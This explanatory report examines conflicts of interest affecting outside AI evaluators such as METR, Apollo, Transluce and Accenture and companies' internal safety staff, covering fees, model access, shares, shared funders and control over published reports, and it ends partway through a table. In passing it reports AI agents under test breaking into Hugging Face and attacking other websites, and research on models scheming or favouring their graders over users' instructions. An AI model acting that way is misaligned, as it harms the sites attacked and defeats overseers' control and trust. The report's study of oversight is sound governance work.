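# Conflict-of-interest disclosure by third-party AI auditors and internal safety teams

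## What a conflict of interest is and who checks frontier AI

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job is to judge something for others also stands to gain or lose from the verdict. Examples include a doctor who takes money from the maker of a drug she prescribes and an accounting firm that sells consulting to a client it audits. Professions deal with such conflicts partly through disclosure, which means telling a client, a regulator or the public about the conflict.

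The same problem arises in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have their own staff test whether a model is safe to release and also let outside organisations test it. Both groups are tied to the company by a salary, a fee, shares, or simply permission to use the model. The definition of a conflict determines which of those ties matter and who should be told about them.

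### The definition

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) separated a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary interest, such as financial gain. He defined a conflict as a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about the primary one. In 2009, a US Institute of Medicine committee built on his work in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defining a conflict as circumstances that raise the risk of undue influence, whether or not it occurs.

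For someone who checks AI models, the primary interest is an accurate judgement about safety. Most secondary interests are respectable. The committee lists professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends alongside money, and explains that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more. AI evaluators also have a non-financial interest in being invited back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, describes what she hears from them: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

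On this definition, a conflict of interest is a fact about a person's situation, so it applies even to people who say, as many do, that money would never sway them. The National Academies committee gives practical reasons for defining it this way. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Judging the person's results instead does not help much, since most readers lack the expertise, and those who have it may find an error only after the damage is done. The committee adds that many professional decisions are close calls, where a plausible case exists for either answer and readers have little to go on except trust in whoever made the decision. Deciding that a model is safe enough to release can easily be a close call of this kind.

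Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee measures by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the discretion the person has. Seriousness depends on the importance of the primary interest, how many people a bad judgement would affect, and whether anyone independent reviews the work. Several of these factors make conflicts more severe for evaluators of frontier models. They have wide latitude over what to test and when to stop, few outsiders can repeat their work, and a great many people may use the model.

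### What a conflict is not

Bias is a distortion in judgement. A conflict of interest makes bias more likely, but a person with a conflict may still judge fairly, and a favourite theory can bias someone with no ties. Fraud is an act, such as hiding a failed test in return for money. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws this line for civil servants in its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* (2003), where it classes a case as misconduct or even corruption once a private interest has actually compromised an official's work.

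Weak methods can spoil an assessment even when the assessors have nothing to gain. After AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two staff members of the evaluation non-profit METR and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site in all. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Readers could not have learned about these limits of time and technique from even a complete list of the investigators' financial ties.

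Lack of access is also a separate defect, though critics often confuse it with lack of independence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for third-party evaluations, lists 20 business days or more as often necessary. Four days would have been just as short for an evaluator with no ties to OpenAI. The two problems can overlap, however, because a company that rations access controls something the evaluator wants, so access can itself become the secondary interest.

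An evaluator who discovers a dangerous flaw may owe the company confidentiality and owe the public a warning. The National Academies committee calls this a conflict of obligation, because either duty could reasonably come first. In a conflict of interest, it is clear in advance which consideration should come first, as when an evaluator's findings could lower the value of her shares in the company.

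### "Actual", "potential" and "apparent" conflicts

Many policies classify conflicts as actual, potential or apparent, but their definitions differ. The OECD defines an actual conflict as one in which an official's private interests could improperly influence their current duties. A potential conflict is one that would arise if the official took on certain duties later. In an apparent conflict, the official's interests look as if they could influence the work but could not.

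*Why there are no "potential" conflicts of interest* (McCoy and Emanuel, 2017) argues that the distinction between potential and actual conflicts should be dropped because it wrongly assumes that a conflict begins only when bias or harm occurs. The National Academies committee similarly objects to contrasting "perceived" conflicts with "actual" ones, because the contrast makes perceived conflicts sound less serious and invites accusations from ill-informed people. The University of British Columbia's *Ethics and Conflict of Interest*, by contrast, defends the separate categories and tests for an apparent conflict by asking whether a reasonable person would think that the professional's judgement is likely to be compromised.

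The OECD and medical definitions differ less than their vocabulary suggests. The OECD's "actual conflict" requires only an interest that could do harm, not proof of harm, so it closely matches the medical definition. Its "potential conflict" is a useful category for cases such as an evaluator who holds shares in a company that her employer does not test yet but may test next year. McCoy and Emanuel's complaint does not apply to her unless she already does the testing and still writes "potential conflict" on the form, even though she has a conflict.

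The committee that dislikes the word "perceived" still holds that policies should reduce the conditions under which reasonable people would suspect improper influence, whether or not there has been any. Auditors distinguish independence in fact, which is freedom from ties that could sway their judgement, from independence in appearance, which is freedom from ties that a reasonable outsider would suspect of swaying it. An AI evaluator needs both, because even a sound report won't protect anyone if nobody believes it.

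### Disclosure, mitigation and prohibition

Disclosing a tie does not remove it. The OECD tells governments to make clear to their officials that registering an interest does not resolve the conflict and that further steps have to be considered. These steps, known as mitigation, can include selling shares (divestment), stepping out of the decision (recusal), or working under a second reviewer who has no such tie. Prohibition goes further and forbids the combination of tie and role outright, for instance by barring anyone who owns shares in a developer from testing its models.

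It is sometimes better to allow a serious conflict of interest than to ban it. The National Academies committee describes a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery. A medical centre may make an exception and let him help design the early trial, because his knowledge may be necessary to do the work safely. In-house AI testing has a similar justification, since a company's engineers usually know its model better than anyone else.

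It also matters who receives the disclosure. The OECD accepts that telling one's own organisation may be enough for a junior official, and expects public disclosure more often from senior ones. The committee wants to limit how much personal detail leaves the institution. In AI, an outside evaluator's client is often the company being tested. That company already knows it pays the evaluator, but a regulator or a member of the public may not. The client does have good reason to want to know whether the evaluator holds shares in a rival developer.

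Two articles critical of current AI assessment carry disclosures of their own. Mother Jones notes that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, writes in *Fortune* about a loophole in the White House's agreement with AI companies, below a note that her firm sells the kind of assurance service she discusses. These disclosures give readers a reason to check the criticism, but they don't show that it is wrong.

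### A test case

Suppose Maria tests models for a non-profit and owns shares in the developer whose new model she has to examine. She runs the tests properly, finds that the model will help users write malware, and reports this accurately, but she never tells anyone about the shares.

Maria had a conflict of interest under both Thompson's definition and the OECD's from the day she accepted the assignment, even though her report contains no bias or fraud. The conflict exists whether or not her contract or the law required her to disclose it.

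Maria's finding went against her own financial interest, which would make it more credible to readers who knew about her shares, but none of her readers do. If the tests had found no problems, the same silence would have hidden a good reason to doubt the result. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* similarly argues that the problem with doctors' industry ties is that editors and readers cannot know whether the money had any effect. Courts expect a judge who might profit from a case to step aside, without first asking whether she would have ruled fairly.

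If the tester had told her employer about the shares, she would still have owned them, but a manager could have given the job to someone else or added a second tester. Selling the shares before she began would have removed the conflict.

### Who does the checking

People who check frontier AI use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer definitions. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it, verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, and an audit is a systematic examination that gives others assurance about claims or about compliance with a standard. In this report, an evaluator tests models and an auditor checks a company against a standard or a claim. The paper calls for much more third-party auditing, and several of its authors work at organisations that could expect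 to do some of it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

In-house safety staff see the most, since they test models during development, assess risks and advise on release. Brundage and colleagues find a "structural conflict of interest" in their position, because the company that wants an honest risk assessment is also racing to ship the product, and safety teams can be pressured to narrow a test or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues also note that outsiders may be free of that pressure but often lack the access they need to assess the risk.

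Non-profits such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio are prominent among outside evaluators. Non-profit status does not guarantee independence. METR has disclosed that its access to company models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, and Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that shared funders and staff moves tie many such groups to one another and to the industry.

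Commercial firms range from consultancies such as Accenture to specialists such as Schellman, which assesses cybersecurity, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Governments also run their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes' pre-release testing with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The conflicts of interest likely to arise for public employees differ from those at commercial firms. The OECD singles out officials who negotiate future jobs while still in office, and an AI company is an obvious future employer for a government tester.

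Embedded evaluators are the newest kind. They come from an outside organisation but work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in mid-September 2026, with Accenture, which has a separate business relationship with Anthropic. OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors.

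It is doubtful that the OpenAI group fits the description. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's own alignment tests, which are meant to catch behaviour such as deception. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they cannot access the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the terms much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam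 Altman, had promised.

Some of these restrictions only limit access, but others affect independence because they give the company some control over the inquiry. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams and can choose which employees they interview. Apollo's terms, as Zvi quotes them, are more mixed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

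These arrangements became a public matter in the autumn of 2026 because AI agents under test had attacked business and government websites that summer. The best-known attack was the Hugging Face break-in. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts it as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on the 12th Altman promised the same for OpenAI. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month asking companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate their conflicts, and California enacted two laws on auditors. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House,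 promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators told NPR that there were still no common standards for how they work with the companies or what their reports must include.

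## The ties between outside auditors and AI companies

An outside evaluator may depend on an AI company for fees, free use of its models, or permission to publish. These ties can bias an evaluator's smaller choices without her noticing, such as whether to put a strange result in the summary or the appendix, though they rarely lead anyone to lie. Most of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced between September and November 2026 combine several such ties.

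### Fees and other business

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company as a client. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, warns in the same article that evaluators who rely on large AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping" those companies' work. Freedman has his own interest in the issue, since Fathom promotes a licensing scheme for auditors as the remedy.

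According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI offers assessors money or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on their findings. That promise removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but an auditor paid a flat fee may still hope for another contract.

Anthropic has disclosed that it pays Accenture, the consultancy it named on 18 September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified paying directly by the "importance and urgency" of the work, but said that funds should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic added that each company expects to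 invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture's share is its own money, not a fee from Anthropic. Accenture is building a new line of business with Anthropic as the first customer, which gives it another reason to want the relationship to go well.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, its family of models. Accenture now offers clients a team of Claude experts and has launched a cybersecurity platform with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's consultants could lose sales and the advice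 they had already given could come into doubt. Keeping Faculty's staff apart from the joint group would help with individual employees' conflicts of interest, but Accenture would still profit from both.

NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged this potential conflict. Anthropic presented Accenture's work with businesses as a qualification, saying that knowing how firms use AI would help it test models, which is a fair point. Anthropic had announced the partnership nine months earlier, but readers who didn't already know about it could not tell from the September announcement that the evaluator also sold Anthropic's product.

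Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the test. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass this test, since a consultancy of its size could argue that it depends on no single client. Under the stricter condition in the evaluators' open letter of September 2026, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture can hardly meet that condition, given its joint business group.

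### Free computing and the need to be let back in

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has other material ties to them. On its website, METR acknowledges using "significant free tokens", the units of text by which companies charge for their models, for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that several companies gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating their models. A company that withdrew this support would therefore disrupt METR's research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

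According to NPR, METR cites this free computing and its access to nonpublic models as reasons to stay on cordial terms with the companies. The access probably gives a company more influence over METR than the computing does. METR could use donations to pay for more of its own computing, but it can get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to CNBC, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

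The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that it accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Taking credits from six companies makes AVERI less dependent on any one of them, but offers less protection on questions where all six want the same answer, such as how demanding audits should be.

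In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model from one of those donors. The test ran in a sealed part of Google's cloud, so that Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not copy the model. When a user on X asked whether DeepMind had paid for the work, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation and pointed to its funding policy.

AVERI still had to make a close call during the test. Google's engineers could not run the model entirely on open-source components without a very large effort, so AVERI agreed to leave some code uninspected. That may well have been sensible, but goodwill towards a donor could influence a decision like this one. The stakes were low in this case because the partners published only the method, without a safety score, and AVERI gave Google the results in a confidential report.

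Evaluators are in a difficult position when the company they evaluate decides how much access they will get next time. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some passages. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

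SecureBio has started in the first tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Starting a newcomer on a small task is reasonable, but it is a problem that Anthropic will decide after reading SecureBio's verdict on Anthropic's own report.

OpenAI's assessors also have future work at stake. According to terms quoted by Zvi, OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second study of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even so, SecureBio publicly reported that OpenAI had given it less time than agreed.

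### Shares, takeovers and job moves

Anthropic's no-equity condition directly addresses evaluators' ownership of its shares. METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its rule used to be looser. In her earlier post, Barnes described accepting some money from AI company staff if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

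The prospect of a takeover can create much the same conflict of interest as owning shares. Zvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Owners who might sell their evaluator to the company it assesses have a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, although its owners could change their minds. The tie also matters less if Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find faults, as planned, and nobody presents its work as independent assurance.

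People also move between auditors and AI companies. Before AVERI, Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, which AVERI discloses on its website. Former employees may feel loyalty or resentment towards their old company, and may still own its shares. An evaluator who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason not to offend it. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded assessors.

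The companies worry more about evaluators taking secrets to a rival. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees observe embedded teams and preventing evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Both measures would protect trade secrets but somewhat reduce independence. Company staff are less likely to speak frankly in front of a colleague, and a ban on simultaneous work, if it covered whole organisations, would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

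METR and Anthropic have chosen to separate the METR team embedded at Anthropic from METR's other researchers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This separation lets METR keep working with several companies, but it leaves fewer METR staff able to check the team's conclusions.

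### Shared funders and friends

Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to AFP, METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund its work. That response addresses direct payment, but not whether METR's donors have money in Anthropic or its staff have friends there.

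Bass (2026) makes the most sweeping version of the funding charge in a post on X. He alleges that most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, is Anthropic stock worth more than $7 billion, and that this money sustains METR and many groups around it. He concludes that METR is in effect on Anthropic's payroll. However, Good Ventures is not on METR's published list of supporters, which includes the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute. The list is incomplete, since it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which can pass on money from donors METR does not name.

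Even if Bass is right about the stock, the influence would be indirect. A damaging report would affect METR's funding only if it lowered Anthropic's value, the loss shrank the foundation's grants, and the cut reached METR. A fee from the audited company involves none of those steps. Funders could have more effect by choosing whom to support, because they are likely to favour evaluators who already share their view of which risks matter.

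Bass's argument also implies two opposite biases. He claims that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic, which would lead it to play down dangers, and that the same network profits from alarm about AI, which would lead it to exaggerate them. NPR says that METR's November 2026 report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development prompted concern in the field and calls for regulation. This is some evidence that METR does not go easy on the company. Bass would probably reply that frightening reports advertise how powerful Anthropic's models are, so one report cannot settle the dispute.

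The evidence of personal ties is firmer because METR disclosed them itself. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. An evaluator may hesitate to write something that could damage a friend's career. People who share an office may also come to share assumptions about acceptable risk and not think to test them.

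Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that it would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. Accountants would count as conflicted if, for example, they had lived with or dated the people they audit. The comparison is useful, but METR's disclosure is too general to support the whole conclusion. The "some staff" it mentions could be people who never work on Anthropic. The six people METR has placed inside the company matter most, and if one of them had a close friend or partner there, METR could replace that person without withdrawing.

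METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in its assessment reports. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR says it sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels from public to tightly restricted. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a company shares an unreleased model, but this system means that METR's public disclosures need not cover everything it knows about its own ties.

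### Checking one's own earlier work

An auditor who has advised a company has a reason to conclude that the advice was good. An auditor who approved the company's work last year may be slow to notice a flaw they missed then. Either can be biased without a financial motive, because an adverse finding would also mean admitting their own mistake.

METR is tied to much of the AI industry because it developed an early version of the idea that companies should strengthen their safeguards as their models' measured abilities grow, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it. If METR finds such a policy inadequate, it is partly criticizing its own idea. In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and its recommendations for OpenAI's safety experiments on the gpt-oss models. It has since reviewed several more Anthropic risk reports and now has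 a team inside Anthropic to assess risks.

Apollo Research is in a similar position at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work testing OpenAI's training methods for preventing "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Apollo will now investigate whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. If a method that looked effective in the joint study turned out only to hide the problem, Apollo would have to revise its own published results.

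An evaluator who knows a company's methods wastes less time and asks better questions. Apollo's joint work with OpenAI has also produced unwelcome results, including one study's finding that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions. But OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation". That protection weakens when the same assessor repeatedly returns to methods it has already helped to test.

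### Who controls the published report

A company that controls publication can change a finding without influencing the evaluator's judgement. It can remove the evidence, soften the wording, or delay the report until after a model's release. Evaluators who expect the company to refuse permission to publish may also leave material out of the first draft.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October because they feared exposing trade secrets. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

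Both companies dispute part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full texts, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators say whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. It matters who decides what is confidential, because the details a company calls trade secrets can be the ones readers need to judge a risk.

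AI companies have influenced what outside evaluators publish about them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR let participating companies approve which nonpublic evidence it could include. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit its summary of an unpaid evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed nonpublic information, according to Reuters, as cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. Tone and emphasis still matter because readers who cannot check the evidence have to judge from the wording how worried to be.

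METR's terms at Anthropic, announced on 15 October, are the strongest of those made public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, which Clubic reports the two sides agreed in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits.

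Apollo's terms at OpenAI are stricter, especially about information from employees. Zvi quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing one person's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can report problems that staff know about but nobody has written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

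Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is sensible when publication would help attackers exploit an unfixed flaw. It is harder to defend when the finding concerns the company's conduct, because publication would mainly embarrass the company.

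Anthropic gives METR more freedom than OpenAI gives Apollo, but a first-tier evaluator at Anthropic needs approval to publish anything, which Apollo does not. An opinion writer in Financial Express suggests a workable division of roles, in which companies could correct errors, supply further evidence and point out security risks, while an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published report would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement.

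### The ties compared

| Tie | How it could change a finding | Example | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | The auditor softens criticism to keep the client | Anthropic pays Accenture | Yes, by Anthropic |
| Other business | A bad result hurts the auditor's own sales | Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group | Public since December 2025, but the press releases on the evaluation did not address the conflict |
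| In-kind support | The evaluator fears losing free computing | METR uses free tokens; AVERI accepts credits from six companies | Yes, by METR and AVERI |
| Need for further access | The evaluator avoids offending the company that decides on its next project | Anthropic may widen SecureBio's access after its current review | Yes, Anthropic announced the possibility |
| Equity or a possible takeover | The evaluator's owners gain from the company's success or goodwill | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire | The Information reported it |
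| Movement of staff | Old loyalties, grudges or hopes of a job affect judgement | Brundage worked at OpenAI before leading AVERI | Yes, by AVERI |
| Shared funders | Donors lose money if the company does badly, or favour evaluators who share their views | Bass alleges that METR depends on a foundation with Anthropic stock | METR names many donors but not their investments; the allegation remains unproven |
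| Personal ties | The evaluator spares friends or shares their assumptions | Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies | Yes, by METR, in general terms |
| Reviewing one's own work | An adverse finding would expose an earlier mistake | Apollo is assessing OpenAI's training after joint work on it | Yes, Apollo described the earlier work |
| Control over publication | The company removes, rewords or delays a finding | Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes, by METR |

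## The conflicts of a company's own safety staff

An employee of an AI company cannot be independent of it in the auditor's sense. The company pays her salary, decides on her promotion and often gives her shares, so a reasonable outsider could suspect her judgement even if it were sound. Disclosing her employment adds little, because readers of a company's safety report already know that its staff wrote it. But she can still disclose what readers usually don't know, such as how much she stands to gain from a release, whether she built the safeguard she is rating, and who could overrule her.

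### Shares and promotion

Anthropic's plan to list on the stock market in November 2026 revealed how much its leaders own. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*, Dario Amodei owns or controls 245 million shares, and each of the other six co-founders has more than 200 million. Anthropic (2026) expected to sell shares at $70 to $78 each. At those prices, Amodei's holding would be worth about $17 billion to $19 billion, and each of the other co-founders would have at least $14 billion in shares. An ordinary safety researcher has far less, but it can still be most of her wealth.

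Suppose Lena tests models for an AI company that has promised her 20,000 unvested shares, worth $2 million at $100 each. She will receive them only if she still works there on certain future dates. Her tests suggest that the safeguards on a new model are too weak. Fixing them would delay the launch by six months, and she expects the delay to lower the share price by 10%.

If the price stays down until she can sell, the delay will cost her $200,000 (20,000 shares × $10). She thinks an immediate launch carries a 5% chance of a serious accident, and that an accident would cut the share price by 40%, which would cost her $800,000. Her expected loss from an immediate launch is therefore $40,000, a fifth of her loss from the delay. Even if the delay removed the risk entirely, she would expect to gain financially from it only if she put the chance of an accident above 25%.

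Giving Lena fewer shares would reduce how much money she could lose but leave the 25% threshold unchanged, because both losses would shrink by the same proportion. Her shares give her a reason to prevent accidents, but a weak one, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

The example may exaggerate the cost of a delay, because the share price could recover before Lena's shares vest. But she could also be fired for objecting and lose all $2 million of her unvested shares, so even a 5% chance of dismissal has an expected cost of $100,000. Past disputes over exit agreements and dismissals at OpenAI make this fear easy to understand.

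Promotion can create the same pressure if Lena's manager is also responsible for releasing the model on time. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that the people who develop a model often run the evaluations too. They have strong incentives to release it quickly and may play down worrying results without realising it. Experiments on self-serving judgement support this possibility. Several developers have also promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. Schuett argues that a pause would be so expensive that the staff involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate.

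### Colleagues, past work and the reporting line

Loyalty can keep people quiet even when they have no money at stake. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. Friendship probably leads people to soften findings more often than threats do, and it can also lead outside evaluators to soften theirs.

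Safety staff often help build the safeguards they later assess, so they have the same reason to overlook flaws as an outside auditor reviewing its own earlier work. Schuett mentions a partial solution in which a separate team tests the model before release, using prompts its developers have not seen. This makes it harder for developers to grade their own work, but members of that team may still own shares in the company.

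Even a frank finding has to reach someone who will act on it. If the safety team reports to an executive who wants to ship, that executive can decide how much the board hears. Schuett notes that outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear. He cites the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information, but cautions that many details remained private.

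Anthropic's structure offers some protection at board level. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust will choose most of the company's directors, and its five trustees have no financial interest in the company. But the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) points out that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A researcher who took her concerns to the board would therefore reach directors chosen mostly by the trust, but shareholders with a great deal to lose could overrule it.

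Lena can disclose her conflicts of interest without giving up her job or shares. She can tell whoever relies on her assessment that she has unvested shares, she designed one of the safeguards, and her manager is responsible for the launch date. The company could then ask someone else to test that safeguard. The company doesn't need to publish her finances. A statement that every assessor owns company shares but none assessed their own work would give outside readers most of what they need.

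### An internal audit function

Some researchers want AI companies to employ people to check the safety staff. In corporate governance, an "internal audit" team evaluates whether a company's risk management and controls work. Internal auditors are employees, so they are less independent than outside auditors, but they report directly to the board instead of to the senior managers whose decisions they examine.

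Internal auditors have a different job from a safety team. A safety team might tell the board that a new model poses little cybersecurity risk. The chief audit executive, who leads internal audit, would tell the board whether the team's tests were good enough to support that conclusion. Schuett adds that internal auditors could give worried employees someone to talk to outside their own chain of command.

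*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed plan. The chief audit executive would propose a programme of audits for the board to approve. Some audits would examine the model, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour. Others would cover the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls, or how the company makes decisions. If managers released a model without the required safety approval, the auditors could carry out an unscheduled review in six to eight weeks.

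Audits of decision-making are the cheapest kind, and their findings stay useful the longest, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures. It still failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited in 2017.

The company could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two, which Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing.

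| Design | Who does the work | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Employees led by the chief audit executive | They know the company, can follow up on repairs, and keep sensitive information inside | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework; auditors recruited from safety teams may check controls they designed |
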